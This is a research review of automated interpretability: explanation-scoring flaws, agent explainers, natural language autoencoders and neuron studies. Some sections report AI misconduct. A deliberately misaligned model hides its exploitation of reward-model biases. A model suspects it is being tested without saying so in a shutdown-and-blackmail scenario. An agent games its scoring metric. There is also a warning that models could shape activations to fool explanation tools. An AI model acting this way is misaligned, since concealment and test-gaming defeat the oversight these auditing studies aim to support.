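In active excerpts, the software that builds these tests marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the excerpt's highest activation. In inactive excerpts, it marks random tokens, and it decides how many to mark by counting all the active tokens in the active excerpts, including the weak ones. Inactive excerpts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, and active ones have 1.9.

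Chen's rule classifies an excerpt as inactive if it has the number of marks that the software gives to inactive excerpts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. The rule needs that number as an input, but a variant that infers it from the marks in each test scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of Gemma features, the original rule scored 0.981 and the language models 0.794, but the variant's advantage over the language models was too uncertain to show that it did better.

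When Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive excerpts had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, barely changed. This suggests that Llama was not relying on counting marks. The study also did not find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks beside 0.5 for guessing, because a rule that ignores the explanation can get 0.97 on the same data.

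Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best such rule and the score from a randomly swapped explanation does not. A judge can meet this standard. Chen tested 49 features of GPT-2 small, cutting new excerpts at random positions so that the location of the peak would not reveal the answer. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, then predicted the activations. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the correct explanation and 0.013 when it was given another feature's.

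Chance also affects the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. When only the random sample of activating examples changed, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero for both models tested. It was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten top-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

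Average scores were much steadier, so a claim that features are easier to explain than neurons can hold up even if most of the individual scores behind it are unreliable. Claims about small differences between autoencoders are less reliable, because in the smaller model the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The noise is also a problem for safety work, where a developer may need to know whether the explanation of a particular feature is right.

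### Do agents write better explanations?

Most explainers write their explanation after reading a fixed set of examples. Since 2025, several groups have built agents, which are language models that can choose experiments and revise an explanation after seeing the results. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), agents form a hypothesis about a feature, write new texts to test it and observe the activations. On hard-to-interpret features, their explanations had 7.7 per cent higher prediction accuracy than those of existing methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. The researchers argue that some features that seem meaningless may just take more than one attempt to explain.

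Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result in a project for SPAR, a research training programme. They first checked 50 explanations of Gemma features from Delphi, the software that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues. They judged 19 inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the next token, two were false and three were hard to read. They then built an agent to address these faults. It could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, look for counterexamples and change the feature's strength while Gemma was writing.

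They also had human interpretability experts write explanations with similar tools. These are the average scores on 27 features:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The project's summary compares a score of 58 per cent for the experts with 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi, but the experts' figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages over all three tests. On either measure the experts came last, and the agent did not beat Delphi, the much cheaper standard method. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining a million features with it would cost at least $390,000.

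The features themselves could limit the scores. If a feature has no describable meaning, neither an agent nor an expert can supply one. The best score by any method averaged 91.6 per cent for features that were active mainly on a single token and 76.7 per cent for the most diffuse ones, though each group had only five features. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider their results weak evidence for this view.

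The explainers had faults too. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and forgot early findings during long investigations. Sometimes it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* may have reported a better result partly because it focused on difficult features, where a single attempt leaves more room for improvement.

However, neither limit explains why the experts did so much worse. If the features had limited the scores, careful human explanations should have scored about as well as Delphi's on detection, not 27 points lower. The scoring method is a more likely cause. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The experts' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. For another, an expert identified the kind of next token the feature predicts and scored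 55 per cent, while Delphi described the input and scored 85.5 per cent.

More than 98 per cent of a feature's activations are weaker than the clean top examples. Explanations that cover these weaker activations need qualifications, which Claude Haiku 4.5, also the judge, apparently had trouble applying. On the embedding test, which compares texts and explanations as lists of numbers, the experts were only 1.6 points behind. The agent adapted to the scoring, in one case making 45 successive attempts at rewording an explanation to gain 2 per cent, without running another experiment. It also seldom tested what features cause, because that did not improve its score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

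These results make it hard to treat a higher score as proof that an explanation is truer. Human explanations can also be wrong, though, and the experts wrote theirs to meet criteria that the same researchers had set.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would use text that the explainer has not seen. Researchers would draw more than one sample, from more than one source, because the ranking of features can change with the sample. They would report the explanation's score beside the scores of a swapped explanation and of the best rule that ignores explanations, and they would choose a judge independent of the explainer. An explainer might mislead its users, so developers need to check its output by means that do not depend on it.

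The contrast texts would have to be hard cases, which for the penalty-kick feature means excerpts about corner kicks and about penalties in other sports. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to features that seem to represent reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They insert particular tokens into other text and search for counterexamples to test whether such a feature responds to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it.

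Any claim about what a feature does requires interventions, which agents can now propose and run. For example, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) looks for what activates a feature, then tests how the feature affects the model's writing in the same contexts. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents built on stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses and then failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. It recommends rejecting a plausible explanation until a causal test succeeds, and leaving failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

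Finally, some of the tests should have known answers, as OpenAI's neuron puzzles did. Researchers have since built larger artificial cases, such as the synthetic model with 16,000 known features in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. Success on artificial features may not carry over to real ones, but published human findings about real models can be an unreliable answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published analyses of circuits to test an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent matched the human explanations about as well as a single-attempt method did, but some of those explanations were themselves open to doubt. One paper had labelled an attention head as attending to the previous token, but the head attended most strongly to that token in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples. Claude could also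 name the individual heads in one of the circuits from memory.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On average, the groups of heads that human experts had identified did better on this test than the agent's groups, which did better than random groups. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable, but not whether the description of their shared function is true.

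## 2026: training copies of a model to put its activations into words

When GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons in 2023, its only information about GPT-2's workings was one number per token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described an explainer that starts as a copy of the subject model, takes activations directly as input and is trained to put them into words. The paper came from Anthropic, and its authors include Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who had both worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations.

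OpenAI's 2023 method also explained one neuron's activity across millions of tokens, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes all the activations at one layer for a single token. OpenAI's method might produce the explanation "active on full stops", while an NLA might produce the explanation that the model is about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation is closer to what a developer needs when a model gives a strange answer, because it concerns that answer rather than the model's parts in general. It is also harder to check, because it can't be used to predict when a neuron will be active in other texts.

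### Learning from known answers

The simplest way to train such an explainer is to use activations whose content researchers already know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and placeholder tokens, where software adds activations from the subject model.

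Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the subject model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions that the researchers made from seven existing collections of labelled text. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which requires no labels because the text contains the answer.

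The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from such models. But for one of the three types of secret tested, getting the model to complete a sentence such as "The secret is" still worked better than using an oracle.

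*Activation Oracles* soon drew criticism. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they gave confident but made-up answers when prompted for specifics. In many apparent successes, the oracle had only recovered the nearby text from the activations and paraphrased it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracles activations from more layers, but this made the oracles only marginally more capable.

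In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the features of sparse autoencoders from their directions alone, without any texts that activate them. The training requires existing explanations, and the researchers used between 12,000 and 48,000 from Neuronpedia for each autoencoder, after a language model had filtered out the poor ones. Their best explainer, based on Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia on just over half of a random sample of new features that passed the same filter. For the smallest model, the figure was below 20 per cent in every layer. An explanation can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's explanations came from the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and an explainer trained on them can learn their mistakes.

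### From activation to text and back

Nobody knows the correct description of most activations, so there are no correct answers to train on. An NLA avoids this problem by translating an activation into text and then translating the text back. If the result is close to the original activation, the text must contain a lot of information about it.

The two translators are separate networks, both copies of the subject model. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with one placeholder, which software replaces with the activation. It then writes four or five short passages without access to the text that the subject model was processing. The reconstructor receives only those passages. It keeps the subject model's layers only up to the one under study, and an extra trained step converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation. For most of its NLAs, Anthropic chose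 a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder minimises the same kind of error, but an NLA has to express the activation in words instead of features.

The loss means little without something to compare it with, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

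FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.50 and the NLA's loss was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the correct answer. The software calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because there is no correct text to compare its output with. The software also cannot trace the error back through the verbalizer's words, because each word is a choice among separate options, not a number that can change slightly.

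The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be in English or to be true. In some early runs, the text became garbled even though the FVE rose. Anthropic prevented this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

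After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for changing the verbalizer's earlier way of writing too much. Progress slowed during training because each doubling of the number of steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could still have developed a private code within readable English. To check, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before the reconstructor read them. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

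Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, he reported that the outputs were often plausible but "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation".

Anthropic released NLAs for several open models, two of which anyone can try on Neuronpedia. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave one of these NLAs the directions of sparse autoencoder features instead of ordinary activations. It produced passable explanations of some features without the supervised training that SAEVerbalizer needs. Lin and Chanin did not know why this worked and called their test "super unscientific".

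### What the explanations found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker even at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still replied in Russian. In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

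The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found examples of this. The result is impressive because the explanations led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong. It also shows an advantage over activation oracles, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

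In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92.

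Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the subject model's behaviour changes to match. Claude was writing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the end of that line, the explanations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

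Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

The researchers then scaled Δ, the difference between the two reconstructions, and added it to Claude's own activation at the line break. Taking the difference removes any errors that the reconstructions share. When the edit was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

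Because the edited text contains the word "mouse", the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference at a single token, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activation had less effect.

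The researchers concluded that the explanation described what Claude believed about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit works much like a new instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The setting was also fragile, and Claude's preference for even numbers was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

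### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave differently in real use. Claude sometimes writes that a scenario looks like a test, but it could also recognise one without mentioning it. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

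To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had a language model check the NLA's explanations for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. One sign was enough to count the response as aware. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 26 per cent of responses counted as aware on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions in coding. In real conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. It was above 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never said that it suspected a test.

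These percentages are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often Claude is aware. The grader checks 50 explanations per response, so if it wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would count about 5 per cent of responses as aware even if none were. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, and the explanations did not mention suspicion even at tokens next to an open statement of it.

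Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Besides comparing tests with real use, they strengthened or weakened a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. After the rewriting, measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

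The NLA therefore detects something related to being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities from a belief that the model is being tested. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because a model that merely responds to artificial prompts could also behave differently in tests.

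### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a complete audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that described 52 biases in reward models, which grade answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide the reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models.

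Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They made no difference to agents that could search only the pretraining text, where agents found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

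NLAs have a large advantage over other tools, but agents using them still failed at least 85 per cent of the time when they had no training data. The agents also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer produced text about individual biases, but not about the idea that connected them.

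The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Some of its output may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The auditor would learn about the motive either way, but only information read from the activation would show that the motive was present when the model gave a particular answer.

Researchers outside Anthropic have also used NLAs to look for hidden training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe how the activations of models that conceal a secret word differ from those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

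### False claims in the explanations

NLAs often confabulate, making fluent but false claims. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were accurate 64 per cent of the time, those about people and other named things 28 per cent, and those about details 24 per cent. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so Anthropic looks for themes that repeat across the explanations and checks them by other methods.

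More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. There was reason to expect that it would, because deleting true claims from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, so training can reward this kind of error.

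Training also made the writing steadily worse, and some of the gains in information were small. On a test of classifying texts from the explanations alone, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 per cent during reinforcement learning, so most of its ability on that test came from the warm start. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all tests of this kind, so they are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with one another.

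In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers at MATS, a research training programme, examined how much these autoencoders depend on the warm start. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

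Falsehoods proved harder to remove. The team had Claude write summaries that were as false as possible, and trained a second NLA from those:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything in its explanations was false. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that an explanation is accurate. The second NLA probably did so well partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. The passage about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction, and an NLA trained only on such passages reached an FVE of 0.67.

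The MATS experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In each, more than 75 per cent of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When Lek, Xia and colleagues trained their own NLAs, this share rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found it roughly flat. Their measure counts any claim that the text does not support, so it may include some true claims about what the model was planning.

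The same explanations contained enough information for a language model that read nothing else to pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. Dingeto changed specific claims in the explanations of a released NLA, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of them. His test misses many real dependencies, so the true share is higher, but the reconstruction clearly depended mostly on the general meaning of the text.

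### Claims about the model's thinking

Developers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for a claim that Claude is planning to deceive someone. The accuracy figures above don't cover claims of this kind.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction test itself, because a description can identify something without correctly explaining it. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, replacing the second half with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, could produce a similar score. An intervention, or in some cases a search of the training data, could expose the error. But there may be no independent test for a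 hidden goal in a real model, which is the case where developers most want to use NLAs.

There is also little evidence so far that NLAs explain the causes of ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from several models and tested which prompt changes altered it. In one case, Gemma misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. With two parameters renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

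They then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of such changes, with and without interpretability tools. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. The result suggests that a tool that can find a motive researchers planted may not be able to explain behaviour that arises by itself. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper.

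Developers could make the explanations less trustworthy by using them to train the model being explained. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, warns that rewarding a model for activations with harmless-looking explanations would encourage it to shape its activations to suit the verbalizer. Anthropic's method avoids this problem because the subject model stays fixed while the NLA is trained.

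### Cost and attempts to improve the method

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the computation required by having the NLA describe the average activation over a stretch of text. This worked well for detecting that a model had made up a passage, because the signs were present throughout, but badly for finding a secret word, which was mostly detectable at a single point.

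They also addressed the false claims directly. For the last 50 steps of training, they used a language model to reward claims that the text supported and penalise those it contradicted. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task to reward explanations for narrowing down the range of possible activations as well as for predicting one. This limited the growth in false claims while keeping most of the gain in information.

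Bazzani and Mossing's tests have known answers that do not depend on reconstruction. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so these tests would reveal less about a stronger model.

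All the test scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at identifying a book's period and naming plausible methods for solving maths problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

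## October 2026: neurons examined again with newer models

To explain a model with sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, developers must first train extra networks. Researchers can study the model's neurons without that step, and some kept doing so after much of the field had moved to learned features.

In October 2024 the research group Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's combination of an explainer and a simulator but changed how both work.

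Llama's neurons differ from GPT-2's because their activations can be strongly negative:

a = SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

SiLU behaves much like the function σ in GPT-2. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can too. One neuron activates most negatively in texts about the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "east coast". Choi and colleagues therefore separately described each neuron's positive and negative sides, now known as poles.

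The explainer, GPT-4o mini, reads 10 to 20 of the texts that most activate each pole and writes 25 candidate descriptions of that pole. The software keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score. Scores for the same pole can differ greatly. In one example, a description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

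With two poles per neuron, this means scoring about 23 million candidates, which would take a lot of compute with a large simulator. The researchers instead trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations. It directly outputs a number from 0 to 10 for each token, so it doesn't need the worked examples or placeholder words that made OpenAI's prompts so long.

They also used distillation, which means training a model on selected outputs so that it produces similar ones in fewer attempts. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidates for each pole of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers trained it further on the best ones. The original model would need about 150 attempts to match the best of 50 from the trained model. The whole database cost about $21,100, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

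On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert made about three attempts per neuron and could see their scores, while the software chose from 25 descriptions. The simulator had also been trained on automated descriptions. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with Llama 3.1 70B, which had not had this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the software and 0.34 for the expert. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but more than a third of each original average had depended on the choice of simulator. The 0.38 is well above the 0.15 that OpenAI reported for GPT-2 XL, though the subject models and texts also differed.

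### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues studied which neurons a model actually uses for a task. They first tested how many of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons are needed for subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured the strength of this preference, m, as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. They then kept a chosen set of neurons working normally and fixed all the others at their average activations:

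faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m normally − m with no neurons)

Here, "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is normally 4.0, falls to 0.2 with no neurons and reaches 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. In the reverse test, disabling only the circuit should almost eliminate the preference. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no sparser.

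Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured the output of the whole feed-forward part, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better method to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, which closed the remaining gap.

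Their other main example was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, and used Transluce's descriptions to pick out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capitals of other states instead. Changing a single neuron in the capital group switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. The Stanford audit had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

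The labels matched the effects of changing the neurons, which is much better evidence than a high activation score. But the 23 neurons are only 9 per cent of those the method found, and the researchers chose them because their labels made sense. Changing one of the six groups, the one for the idea of a state, did not affect the top answer.

### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project and helped write *Zoom In*, the paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. In October 2026, when he was at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

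His main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and extends it step by step, each step building on an earlier one. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

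If superposition is correct, a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they seldom interfere, so knowing one of the neuron's functions gives no clue to the others. Under recursive generalization, a researcher who knows the main function has some idea where to look for the rest.

However, a plausible chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so an account invented after seeing a neuron's activations is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because the intermediate steps should appear in order if the account is correct. Cammarata has done this and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even if such an account is correct, "iy" would be a poor basis for predicting that the neuron will respond to "do it yourself".

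### The case against superposition

Much of Cammarata's argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found a neuron for cat faces and car fronts. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a news report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that Cammarata now interprets this neuron as a detector of V shapes. Besides pointed faces and car fronts, the neuron responds to flames and to the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, move its activation in the opposite direction.

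The fireboats are good evidence against the old interpretation, because they resemble cats and cars only in shape. A stricter test would choose V shapes in advance and count how many activate the neuron, as the Stanford audit did with days of the week.

The other famous case was a car signal that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The old method, which generated an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, had produced images of dogs because the training data contained so many of them. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the supposed combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

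He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

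In the most extreme experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one had replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is a less severe test of superposition than it seems, because features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues shared space only when they were rare, and curves and circles appear in most photographs.

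Superposition could also be absent from neurons but present elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer for each token, where there is much more need for compression. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons write to a list of only 1,600 numbers. She thinks superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

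Gao also reports Cammarata's finding that sparse autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. Puri and colleagues had found the opposite in Gemma 2 2B, where features scored higher than neurons on purity but lower on clarity. The result may depend on the model and how researchers measure breadth.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Cammarata contrasts his new estimate with the 2023 project's finding that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable "by our most generous measure". The two figures measure different things, so the fifty-fold difference between them does not show an equal improvement in understanding. The older figure is based on the scores that Bills and colleagues published for GPT-2. About 1.5 per cent of neurons scored above 0.718, so the cut-off for counting a neuron as interpretable was probably close to 0.7, a score at which an explanation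 accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Explainer | GPT-4 with a fixed set of examples | Newer tools, including agents that run experiments |
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Activations that count | All those in the scoring excerpts | Mainly strong ones |
| Criterion | The explanation predicts activations well | The pole has one main job |
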